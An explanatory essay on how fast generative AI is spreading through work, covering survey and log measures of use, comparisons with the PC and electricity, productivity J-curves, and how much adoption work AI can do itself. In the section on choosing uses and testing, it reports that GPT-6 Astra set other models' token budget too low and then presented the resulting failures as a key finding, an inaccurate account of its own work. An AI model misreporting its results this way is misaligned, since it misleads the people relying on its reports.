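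Usage logs don't rely on memory, but they require other assumptions. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used records of visits to AI websites from Windows computers to estimate the share of working-age people who used AI. It excluded anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded use of any kind in a month, since such infrequent users could lower the estimate, then adjusted for people without computers and for use on phones. It estimated that 26.3% of Americans used AI in 2025, well below the nearly 40% that Bick and colleagues had found in late 2024. The phone adjustment assumes that people divide their AI use between phones and computers in the same proportion as their general internet use. If phones account for a larger share of AI use, the estimate is too low.

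### From users to hours

Hours show depth of use better, but people don't log their time with a chatbot. Bick and colleagues ask how many days respondents used AI for work in the past week and roughly how long they used it on those days. The longer answers are "1 to 4 hours" and "more than 4 hours". According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, the published series uses the midpoint between the lowest and highest totals consistent with each person's answers. Someone who used AI for one to four hours on each of five days has a possible total of 5 to 20 hours, which the series records as 12.5.

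The estimates have risen since 2024, partly because the method seems to have changed:

| Period | Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI |
|---|---|
| August 2024, first estimate | 0.5% to 3.5% |
| Late 2024, as estimated in 2025 | 1% to 5% |
| Late 2024, current series | 4.1% |
| Second quarter of 2026, current series | 6.3% |
| August 2026, current series | 5.3% |

The range of 1% to 5% comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) and has a midpoint of 3%, but the current series gives 4.1% for about the same time. Comparing the 2024 estimate of 0.5% to 3.5% with the latest figure of 5.3% therefore exaggerates the growth. Within the current series, the share of hours rose by about half in a year and a half, then lost nearly half of that gain in one summer.

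People often say that American workers use generative AI for roughly 5% of work hours in 2026, but that figure dates from early in the year. Nielsen, in *AI Use in the Real World*, takes it from *Mind the Gap: AI Adoption in Europe and the U.S.*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, which found that 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026 and that this use made up 5.2% of all work hours.

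Most of the growth in time spent using AI at work came from new users. According to the FRED Blog, the share of workers who had used AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of 39%. The share of work hours spent using AI rose by 54% over roughly the same period. Together, these figures imply that the average weekly user's time with AI grew by only about 11%, even though models improved a lot.

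Lazer and colleagues found that the 9% of workers who said AI saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. AI use has also grown much faster in some occupations than in others. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming put the share of scientists' work hours assisted by generative AI at 3.2% in the third quarter of 2025, 12.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and 10.1% in the second. The swings suggest a small sample, but the increase is large.

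Countries also differ more in how much workers use AI than in how many workers use it. In early 2026 about 35% of workers in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands used generative AI at work, compared with 43% in the United States. But Nielsen reports that American workers spent about twice as large a share of their hours using it as workers in those three countries, and more than three times as large a share as workers in Germany, France and Italy.

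AI is used less in poorer countries. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that uptake exceeds 50% in some countries but is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Comin and Mestieri found a similar pattern for twentieth-century technologies, which reached poor countries with shorter and shorter delays but were used little there. The AI gap, though, is only a few years old, and poorer countries may still close it.

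### How many tasks AI touches

AI could account for few hours because people use it for few tasks or because it makes those tasks quick. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) looked at tasks directly in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, analysing almost 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini app, AI search mode and developer interface from two weeks in April 2026. Automated classifiers separated work from private use and matched the work to a standard American list of occupations and tasks.

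Some AI use turned up in 68% of occupations, which together employ about 88% of American workers. In the median occupation with any use, AI appeared in 21% of tasks. The median across all occupations would be lower, because nearly a third had no use. Only 3% of occupations, including software testers and human resources specialists, had AI use in more than three quarters of their tasks.

A task can count even if few of the people who do it use AI, because the classifiers discarded only groups of conversations with fewer than ten users. The 21% therefore doesn't mean that a typical worker uses AI for a fifth of their tasks. But the data also leave out Google's coding tools and paid use of the developer interface, which includes much of the use by large firms. Use is probably deepest in these places.

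Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, measured how many workers use AI for each task. They asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they regularly did, and which of those they used AI for. According to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the same title (2026), AI use reached at least a fifth of workers in more than 80% of occupations and on more than 40% of tasks. It reached at least half of workers in only 40% of occupations and on fewer than 3% of tasks.

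For almost every task, most of the people who do it don't use AI for it, even where some of their colleagues do. This is hard to explain by a lack of capability alone, since AI is apparently good enough for those colleagues. But two people with the same task description can do rather different work. "Prepare reports" might mean filling in a form for one of them and weeks of research for the other.

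Surveys and chat logs also differ on which tasks people use AI for. Bick and colleagues compared their survey results with studies of chats on Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, and the correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4. The chat studies use classifiers to label conversations by task, usually without information about the user's occupation. When a lawyer asks for help with the wording of a contract, the classifier may label the task "edit written materials", which the official list places under editors. More than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations were given this label, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that include the task.

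Google's task data aren't public, so Bick and colleagues couldn't include them. If Google's classifiers also assign many kinds of work to a few generic tasks, the 21% would be too low.

People mostly use AI to help with tasks rather than automate them. In the Google data, less than 10% of conversations about non-routine intellectual work were attempts to automate a task from start to finish. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of firms used AI to assist with tasks and only 2% had reduced employment because of it.

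### How AI compares with the PC and the internet

AI has spread faster at work than the personal computer did, though in 2024 the two seemed to be spreading at the same speed. The Harvard University tracker now estimates that AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time computers took, a figure it hasn't lowered to match the August drop. AI went from 26% of workers to 45% in less than two years, while computers took nine years, from 1984 to 1993, to go from 25% to 46%. AI has also spread faster at work than the internet did, counting from ChatGPT's release.

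The comparison changes once hours come in. The share of all labour that AI touches is

share of workers who use AI × share of their hours in which they use it

In August 2026, 40.5% of workers used AI, and the average user spent about 13% of the working week with it, or a little over five hours out of 40. If users and non-users work equally long, workers spent 5.3% of all working hours with AI (40.5% × 13%). For studying the economy, this share of hours is a better starting point than the 40.5%.

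AI is used in 5.3% of all labour today. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC came out, 25% of workers used a computer. Computers would have reached the same 5.3% share if those workers used them for 21% of their time, or about eight and a half hours a week. Many early users were typists, bookkeepers and clerks, who could easily have spent more time than that. If the average user spent half the week at a computer, computers were used in 12.5% of all labour, more than twice AI's share today.

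This calculation shows only what would have to be true, because the 1984 figures count users, not their hours. But it means AI could be well ahead of the PC in uptake and well behind it in depth of use at nearly the same age. So Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that AI has spread more slowly than the PC by depth of use is still plausible, even though AI's lead in uptake has grown.

Comparing hours of use also favors the PC over AI in one way, because hours don't measure how much work the machine does. A typist who worked at a computer all day counted as using it 40 hours a week, even if it did little more than a typewriter. A programmer can give an AI agent a day's work in ten minutes and may report only those ten minutes.

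### What each position would expect by 2028

The share of work hours spent using AI has risen from 4.1% to 6.3%. People who extend the historical trend see this as the start of deeper use, and they expect hours to keep rising because uptake has been fast. They consider shallow use normal for a technology less than four years old. Firms' plans give this view less support. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports a survey in which executives in seven countries expected only a further 4% of firms, on net, to start using AI in the next three years, so most of the growth would have to come from firms that already use it.

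The normal-technology view holds that "deployment is not diffusion", so it predicts a gap like the one between the 60.8% of people who use AI and the 5.3% of hours spent using it. Its defenders can add that users spend only slightly more of their time with AI than they did in 2024, despite much better models. But two years is a short time to reorganise a firm, and the numbers would look much the same if a faster change were just beginning.

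People who expect AI to handle its own adoption can interpret shallow use in more than one way. Patel would see it as evidence that AI still can't do most jobs. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* supports this. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

Some of the gap does look like friction, though. In the survey Nielsen describes, 47% of workers without formal AI training used AI if their employer encouraged it, compared with 10% if their employer didn't. Employers may encourage AI mainly where it is useful, so encouragement probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

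None of the three camps has a published forecast of work hours, but one can work out roughly what their arguments imply. The figures for 2028 in this table are illustrations:

| | Workers who use AI | Share of users' hours | Share of all work hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 40.5% | 13% | 5.3% |
| 2028, normal technology | 55% | 15% | 8% |
| 2028, trend continues | 65% | 20% | 13% |
| 2028, drop-in AI workers arrive in 2027 | 75% | 40% | 30% |

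The normal-technology row assumes that more workers try AI but few change how they work. In the next row, the average user spends a full day a week with AI. The last row follows Aschenbrenner's timetable. Someone who agrees with Patel that AI won't be able to learn on the job for another five to ten years would expect a 2028 figure close to the normal-technology one.

If the share of hours keeps growing as it did between late 2024 and August 2026, it will reach about 7% by August 2028. Without the August 2026 survey, the projection rises to about 12%, so we can't choose between the first two forecasts just by extending the trend.

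*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) regularly collects forecasts about AI from computer scientists, economists and other experts. According to a prediction-market question, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, the panel expects 8% of work hours to be AI-assisted in 2027 and 18% in 2030. Growth at a constant annual rate would give about 10.5% in 2028, roughly midway between the normal-technology figure and the continued trend.

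If drop-in workers arrive, spending on agents may be a better measure of adoption than hours of use, since people could hand over whole projects and spend less time with AI themselves. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. OpenAI's staff are far from typical workers, and they don't pay those prices. But a similar rise at insurers or hospitals would be early evidence for the third view, even if the surveys still showed AI use at 5% of hours.

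## Whether the delay between adoption and productivity has shortened

Adoption lags don't cover what happens after a technology arrives, so an economic forecast for AI also needs an estimate of the years between its adoption and a measurable effect on productivity.

People who think impact delays have also shortened usually cite three technologies. Steam took about 80 years to have its main effect on productivity, electricity about 40 and the personal computer about 15. These periods start around the time of invention, so they include the wait for uptake as well as the impact delay.

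### Why the electric motor took 40 years

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation for such a delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power stations had sold electricity since 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to Antoine Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's work. Manufacturing productivity took off only in the 1920s.

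In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron shafts that ran the length of each floor, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. All the shafts had to turn even if only one machine was in use. Long shafts wasted power, so builders stacked several floors around the engine and made them strong enough to hold the heavy equipment. Machines stood where they could get power, which was often not the best place for the work.

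At first, factory owners bought electric motors to turn the same shafts. This saved some fuel but left the factory as it was. The large gains came with unit drive, in which each machine has its own small motor. Without shafts, a factory could spread out over one floor of a light, cheap building, with machines arranged in the order materials passed through them. Workers could stop one machine without stopping the rest.

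The change took decades partly because old factories still earned money and their owners had already paid for them, so tearing them down early was seldom profitable. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design for unit drive.

*The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Nicholas Crafts, 2001) reports that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by 0.5% a year from 1899 to 1919 and by 5.3% a year in the following decade. Productivity sped up more in industries that installed more unit drive, and from this David and Gavin Wright estimated that unit drive added 2.4 percentage points a year to growth, half of the acceleration. The true effect could be smaller, because the best-run industries may have been quick both to install motors and to improve in other ways.

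A firm that gives its staff a chatbot but doesn't otherwise change their work is much like a factory owner who used an electric motor to turn the old shafts.

### The productivity J-curve

Redesigning a factory costs money before it earns any, and *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains how this distorts productivity statistics. Much of the investment that must accompany a general-purpose technology is intangible, such as developing new procedures and training staff. Statisticians count new machines as part of the economy's output but mostly leave out these intangible investments. A firm that is reorganising therefore looks less productive than it is. When the reorganisation pays off, its productivity seems to grow faster than it really does. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

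Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce goods worth $100,000 a year. For four years, five of them stop making goods to redesign the firm's work. After that, the five go back to making goods, and all 100 workers are 10% more productive.

| | Workers making goods | Output | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | $10.0 million | $100,000 |
| Years 1 to 4 | 95 | $9.5 million | $95,000 |
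| From year 5 | 100 | $11.0 million | $110,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 5%, then rises by almost 16%. If statisticians counted the redesign as output, valued at its cost, measured productivity would not fall and would then rise by 10%.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American total factor productivity in 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures, once they counted the intangible investment that went with computer hardware and software. They inferred the value of that investment from share prices, which would be risky for AI today. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, calculates that seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's release. Nobody knows how much of that rise reflects useful new ways of working rather than investors' hopes.

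The dip in productivity can also be a real loss, as when staff make mistakes with a new system. World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?* describes evidence that productivity at manufacturing firms follows a J-shape after they adopt new technology, falling before it rises. The later gains go to firms that get through the early losses, so the average adopter may do worse than the curve implies.

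### Steam, electricity and computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists called this the Solow paradox, but Crafts found it more puzzling that anyone had expected computers to do more for productivity so soon.

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) uses growth accounting, which divides growth in output per worker among its sources. Steam added only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points a year to British productivity growth before 1830. Computers and communications equipment were already adding 0.68 points a year in the United States between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever did.

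The peak periods and contributions in the table come from Crafts's two papers. The figure for electricity is approximate.

| | Steam (Britain) | Electricity (US) | Computers and communications (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak period | 1850–70 | 1919–29 | 1996–2001 |
| Contribution at peak (points a year) | 0.41 | about 1 | 1.79 |
| Usual starting point | Watt's patent, 1769 | Pearl Street, 1882 | IBM PC, 1981 |
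| Years to peak | 81 to 101 | 37 to 47 | 15 to 20 |
| First commercial sale | Newcomen's engine, 1712 | Pearl Street, 1882 | UNIVAC, 1951 |
| Years to peak | 138 to 158 | 37 to 47 | 45 to 50 |

Crafts puts the delay at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity, but gives no number for computers and says only that their impact appeared "quite fast". His data on computers end in 2001. American productivity growth slowed a few years later, so the impact of computers probably peaked in the late 1990s.

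With the usual starting points, each delay is about half as long as the one before, or shorter. If AI's delay were half the PC's 15 years, its main effect would come around 2030. But the IBM PC was a small, cheap version of a machine that firms had been buying for 30 years. Counted from the first commercial sale, computers took slightly longer than electricity, and a similar delay for AI would put its main effect in the late 2060s. Electricity's delay also looks much longer with an earlier starting point. The San Francisco Fed speech *The AI Moment?* counts nearly 100 years from Michael Faraday's experiments to faster productivity growth.

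Three cases would be too few to establish a trend even if everyone agreed on the dates, and the delays had different causes. Steam was slow mainly because it was expensive. A horsepower of steam cost a textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and water power remained cheaper for many users. The cost fell to £8 by 1870, after engineers had learned to build reliable high-pressure engines. Electricity was slow largely because factories had to be redesigned. AI models are improving and getting cheaper far faster than steam engines did, so a delay like steam's should be much shorter this time, but this is little evidence of how long reorganisation will take.

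Crafts's method may also make computers seem to have raised productivity sooner than they did. Growth accounting assumes that firms earn a normal return on the equipment they buy, so a computer counts as a contribution as soon as someone installs it, even if it turns out to be useless. Of the 0.68 points a year for 1974 to 1990, 0.41 come from this assumption and 0.27 from efficiency gains in making the equipment. Neither part measures whether banks or shops got more done because they had computers. Crafts cites a study that looked for faster productivity growth in industries that invested in computers between 1974 and 1991, and found none. Productivity growth outside the computer industry picked up noticeably only after 1995.

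The delay can also be measured from the date a technology reached a given level of use. About 25% of American workers used a computer in 1984, 12 years before the productivity boom that began around 1996, and 46% did in 1993, three years before it. Electric motors supplied roughly half of factory power by about 1920, just as manufacturing productivity took off. In both cases, productivity growth picked up soon after the technology reached about half of its potential users or uses.

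The forecast depends heavily on whether it is based on how many workers use AI or how much they use it. In May 2026, 45% of American workers used AI. Comparing that with the point when electric motors supplied half of factory power would suggest a boom around the end of the decade. But the share of factory power measures depth of use, and generative AI assists with about 5% of working hours. That is close to the electric motor's share of factory power in 1899, two decades before the payoff, though hours and horsepower aren't really comparable.

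The University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* quotes Crafts as saying that, with AI, "time-lags are to be expected", as the earlier technologies show. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, draws on the same research and says that, if computers are a guide, AI's effect will come sooner than that of steam or electricity. It may not, however, bring the spectacular growth that some enthusiasts predict.

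### A timetable from the computer era

Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, worked out a more detailed timetable from American industries that invested in computers and communications equipment (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*). The investment modestly reduced productivity growth for the first four years. Gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked at about 0.6 percentage points in year 12. If ChatGPT's release in 2022 corresponds to the launch of the IBM PC in 1981, AI's first clear gains should come around 2030 and the peak around 2034.

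Those dates look too early even if AI follows the computer's path exactly. Zhao's (赵) *从创新到生产力爆发的“时滞”*, a fuller account of Peng's study in the Chinese financial press, explains that the 0.6 points are the effect of a one-point rise in the share of such investment in an industry's capital. The years are counted from that investment, not from the launch of the PC, so an industry that invested in 1990 would have reached its peak gain around 2002.

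Furman dates the start of the American data centre boom to mid-2024. Counting from then moves the two dates to 2032 and 2036, and later investment would raise productivity later still. For the whole economy, Peng finds that the computer boom came about 15 years after the IBM PC. The same lag would put an AI boom at about 2037.

Even 2024 may be the wrong year from which to measure the delay. Insurers bought their own computers in the 1980s, but those that use AI today mostly rent it from companies that own the data centres. It is therefore hard to tell from spending on data centres when insurers begin to change how they work.

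Peng gives three reasons why computers were slow to raise productivity: chips and telecoms equipment stayed expensive until the 1990s, applications such as the internet needed many users before they were worth much, and firms had to reorganise. The first two matter less for AI, because the price of using a model has fallen faster than PC prices did and a firm can benefit from AI before its customers or competitors have it.

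Reorganisation may not have become faster. Each dollar of computer hardware needed at least $1.70 of intangible investment, about two thirds of it for software and databases and the rest for reorganising work. The industries that invested most in redesigning work gained more than those that bought hardware first or bought the most of it. Investment in AI hardware is growing faster than computer investment did at the same stage, but investment in reorganisation, which Peng measures by the pay of staff who work on it, seems to be growing more slowly.

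Spending on reorganisation picked up only in the mid-1990s, a decade after PCs reached people's desks, and the productivity boom began at about the same time. So firms may have spent most of the 15 years putting off the reorganisation rather than waiting for it to pay off. If so, a firm that reorganised around AI today could see results fairly quickly, and the delay for the economy would depend mainly on when firms start. Whether AI could do some of the reorganising itself would then matter a great deal.

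Lichtenberg thinks staff resistance could make the delay longer than in Peng's timetable. In one survey, 29% of knowledge workers admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. The firms behind the survey have a commercial interest in AI adoption, and "sabotage" can include ordinary reluctance, so the survey is weak evidence of a longer delay.

### Productivity in 2026

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, so AI isn't visibly speeding up productivity growth.

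Productivity growth has picked up in recent years. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that most of the increase came before the recent advances in AI, and that AI's effect on productivity appears small so far. They still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects.

Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Schneider (2026), in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*, reports that Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, sees AI investment raising demand and inflation now but gave no date for the productivity gains.

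AI's benefits are easier to find in particular jobs than across the economy. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'* that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link between the two across the economy, but a gain of about 30% in two specific uses. A briefing by Brookings (2026) describes a field study in which customer support staff with an AI tool resolved 15% more issues an hour.

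In a survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues, about 90% of firms reported that AI had no impact on their employment or productivity over the previous three years, according to Brookings. IP Carrier's *NBER Study Finds "No Productivity Impact" from AI So Far* (2026) gives the share as more than 80%. The executives did expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which is less than half a percentage point a year.

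### Telling a slow technology from an early J-curve

We would expect these figures if AI were having very little effect, but rough arithmetic shows that we would also expect them early in a J-curve.

If people get 15% more done in the 5% of working hours in which they use AI, output per hour would be about 0.8% higher than without it. Spread over the nearly four years since ChatGPT's release, that gain would add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

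Uncounted investment could hide even this small gain. An Atlanta Fed survey implies that American firms will spend roughly $280 billion on AI-related intangibles in 2026, or about 0.8% of GDP. If statisticians counted none of this spending as output, measured output would be about 0.8% too low, and the gain would not appear in the statistics. But they count most software as investment, so the true understatement is smaller.

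The arithmetic also limits how much the J-curve can explain. If leaving out some investment makes measured GDP less than 1% too low, AI can't already be transforming the economy without the statistics showing it.

Ordinary data revisions can change measured productivity about as much as AI does over several years. Early in 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimate of American jobs in March 2025 by 898,000, or around 0.6%. If output stays the same, a lower job count means higher measured productivity.

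Data on individual firms and industries would tell the two explanations apart sooner than national totals:

- On the J-curve account, firms that reorganised around AI in 2023 and 2024 should be pulling ahead by the end of the decade, while firms that have only just started should be going through a dip. If AI is simply a weak technology for most work, early and late adopters should look much the same.
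- Spending on reorganisation should be high and rising. A firm that has bought subscriptions and changed nothing else isn't at the bottom of a J-curve, because it hasn't made the investment that is supposed to pay off.
- Industries well placed to use AI should speed up first. Zhao reports that Peng would watch information, professional services, insurance and finance. Their productivity has grown faster than average for decades, so they would have to beat their own past trend and not just other industries.

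The J-curve can be used to explain any disappointing year as one before the payoff, so it helps to set a date in advance. If productivity growth hasn't sped up by the mid-2030s in industries that invested heavily in AI by 2024, AI won't have followed the computer's path. A clear acceleration in those industries by 2028 would be good evidence that the delay has shortened.

### What economists and other forecasters expect

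In 2026 surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, economists expected AI to become very capable yet barely changed their forecasts of economic growth. For the next few years, this is consistent with the delayed productivity gains from electricity and computers. Forecasts of ordinary growth over several decades are harder to defend, because even a long delay eventually ends. An economist who expects capable AI and ordinary growth in 2050 must think either that AI's gains will be modest or that they will only replace the gains from earlier technologies as those run out. The second view is reasonable, because American income per person grew at close to 2% a year for more than a century, including while electricity and computers spread. But it may be wrong if AI can do most of the work that people do, which neither of those technologies could.

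The public seems to expect faster change. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled three paths to 2030 and surveyed American adults. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and GDP grows by 15% a year. The median adult's answers fit the scenario in between, in which cognitive employment falls by 4%.

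In a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports these dates and attributes the later one partly to the time needed for deployment. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility and not adoption in both questions, so the 69-year gap can't be an estimate of how long AI will take to spread. It mostly shows how much people's forecasts change when a question is about occupations instead of tasks.

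## How much of the work of adopting AI can be done by AI

American firms put off reorganising around the PC until the mid-1990s, which is partly why computers took so long to raise productivity. The delay could be much shorter this time if AI can do the reorganising and the rest of the adoption work. In 2026 AI is already good at writing the software that adoption requires, but much less useful for the rest of the work.

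### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an industry would need 20 years to adopt AI if people did everything. AI can do some of the work s times as fast as people. The rest of the time goes on waiting for people, laws and capital, and AI doesn't shorten it. Then

years to adopt = (years of work AI can do ÷ s) + years of waiting

If AI can do 12 of the 20 years' work ten times as fast, adoption takes 12/10 + 8 = 9.2 years. Infinitely fast AI would only reduce this to 8 years. If AI can do 18 of the 20 years' work ten times as fast, adoption takes 18/10 + 2 = 3.8 years.

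| | No speed-up | Ten times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do 12 of the 20 years | 20 | 9.2 | 8 |
| AI can do 18 of the 20 years | 20 | 3.8 | 2 |
| AI can do 12, and someone halves the waits | 16 | 5.2 | 4 |

Once AI works ten times as fast as people, making it even faster shortens adoption by at most 1.8 years in any of these cases. Halving the waits saves four years, and having AI do another six years' worth of human work saves more than five. Two people who agree about how fast AI works can therefore disagree about whether adoption will take four years or nine, because they disagree about how much of the work AI can do and whether anyone can shorten the waits.

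The formula assumes that each step starts when the last one ends. Real firms train staff while they wait for approval, so their total times would be shorter, but speeding up the training might then save no time.

Here is one way the 20 years could break down. The numbers are made up, since nobody has measured them, but they show where a cautious and an optimistic forecaster might part:

| Part of the adoption work | Years | AI can do (cautious) | AI can do (optimistic) |
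|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting data and old software | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Choosing uses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Testing | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Training staff | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Redesigning jobs | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Approval and liability | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Replacing equipment | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 18 |

### Connecting data and old software

Some of the best evidence that AI can do a large share of adoption work comes from hobbyists. Volunteer teams used to spend years rebuilding the source code of a commercial video game from the finished program. By October 2026 AI could do much of this work, as 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026), and mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products had appeared. An insurer with a 40-year-old claims system whose programmers have retired has a similar problem.

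TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that decompiling games suits AI agents because they can automatically check each attempt against the original game. The insurer can check against its old system in the same way if it wants identical behavior on a new machine, but it has nothing to compare against if it wants the system to do something new, such as sending the simple claims to an AI.

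Professional programmers at Google, working with AI agents, completed a complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier, according to The Decoder. If AI sped up all five years of software work in the table by that much and sped up nothing else, the total would fall from 20 years to about 16.

AI can sometimes avoid integration by using old software through the screen, as an employee does. OpenAI advertises that its GPT-6 Astra model can fill in online forms, update customer records, and install and test software. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. That is fast progress, but a model with a 72.6% success rate would finish a job made up of five such tasks only about 20% of the time if nobody corrected its mistakes.

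People still check AI's work, and checking takes a growing share of the time. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, describes how her team's bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it after she produced a very large set of changes with AI's help.

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, should be one of the easiest places to hand work to AI. AI writes most of its production code. But humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on one of its models, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research.

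The 88% is the share of changes that involved a person, whether a programmer spent a day on the change or typed one instruction, so it doesn't measure how much of the work people do. Still, someone has to be available for nearly nine changes in ten, which limits how much faster the whole process can go.

A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, as reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true, because AI may be doing a lot of useful research work while the remaining problems get harder, which would keep overall progress about as fast as before. The company also has a reason to sound more modest in a safety report than in an interview.

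### Choosing uses, testing and redesigning jobs

Software work is unusually easy to check. Most other adoption work requires judging what a particular organisation needs. Epoch AI has tested this kind of judgement on its own staff's work.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in the October round, six models each got 11 realistic tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task, with no human help. A drop-in AI worker would have to succeed under similar conditions.

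Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on which Epoch AI would judge an employee's work. They stress that this doesn't put AI 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier criteria. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every output if an employee had submitted it. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newer models Epoch AI tested in November also fell short of the employee standard.

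The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out. Similarly, a firm that asks AI where to use AI may get a long list of plausible ideas within a minute, then need its own managers to work out which are practical.

GPT-6 Astra made a more worrying mistake in testing. It ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, which limits how much text a model can process or produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A hospital that relied on an AI to run its pilot of a new tool could reject a good tool because the pilot was set up badly, or buy a bad one.

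Epoch AI's test may understate what AI can do in practice, because it doesn't give the AI feedback and a second try, as a new employee would get. Its tasks are also unusual, since few firms design AI experiments. But other tests of complete pieces of work have given similar results. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes freelance projects, such as architectural drawings or video animation, to a standard that a paying client would accept. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.8. That is about six times the original best score, but a client would still reject about 84% of the projects.

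How much work AI can do depends on how good the work has to be. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study in which models from late 2025 did minimally sufficient work on about 65% of tasks. Their chance of doing superior work never rose above 50%, however long the task. A firm that accepts minimally sufficient work can therefore hand over far more of it to AI than a firm that needs better work.

Firms have started to redesign jobs around the tasks that AI does well enough. Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with other tasks as AI becomes good enough at each. Epoch AI needed no consultants and apparently very little time to make its change, but it is a small organisation that studies AI.

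Some workers rearrange their jobs without a formal project. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (August 2026) reported on a survey of 1,106 employed Americans, one in five of whom had AI doing at least one task that used to go to a coworker or contractor. This change is much smaller than redesigning a department, which may involve merging teams and closing some posts. AI can draft the new organisation chart, but managers still have to get staff to accept it, including those who would lose by it.

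Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, gives another reason to doubt that AI can take over whole jobs soon. He thinks Claude Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but he points out that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs. Whoever redesigns a nurse's or site manager's job around AI has to decide what happens to the other tasks.

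### Training staff

Outside software, training is probably the most promising part of adoption work for AI to do. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025), the field study that Brookings describes, found that customer support staff with two months' experience and an AI assistant did as well as staff with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The AI had learned from past conversations what good answers looked like, and it showed beginners while they worked.

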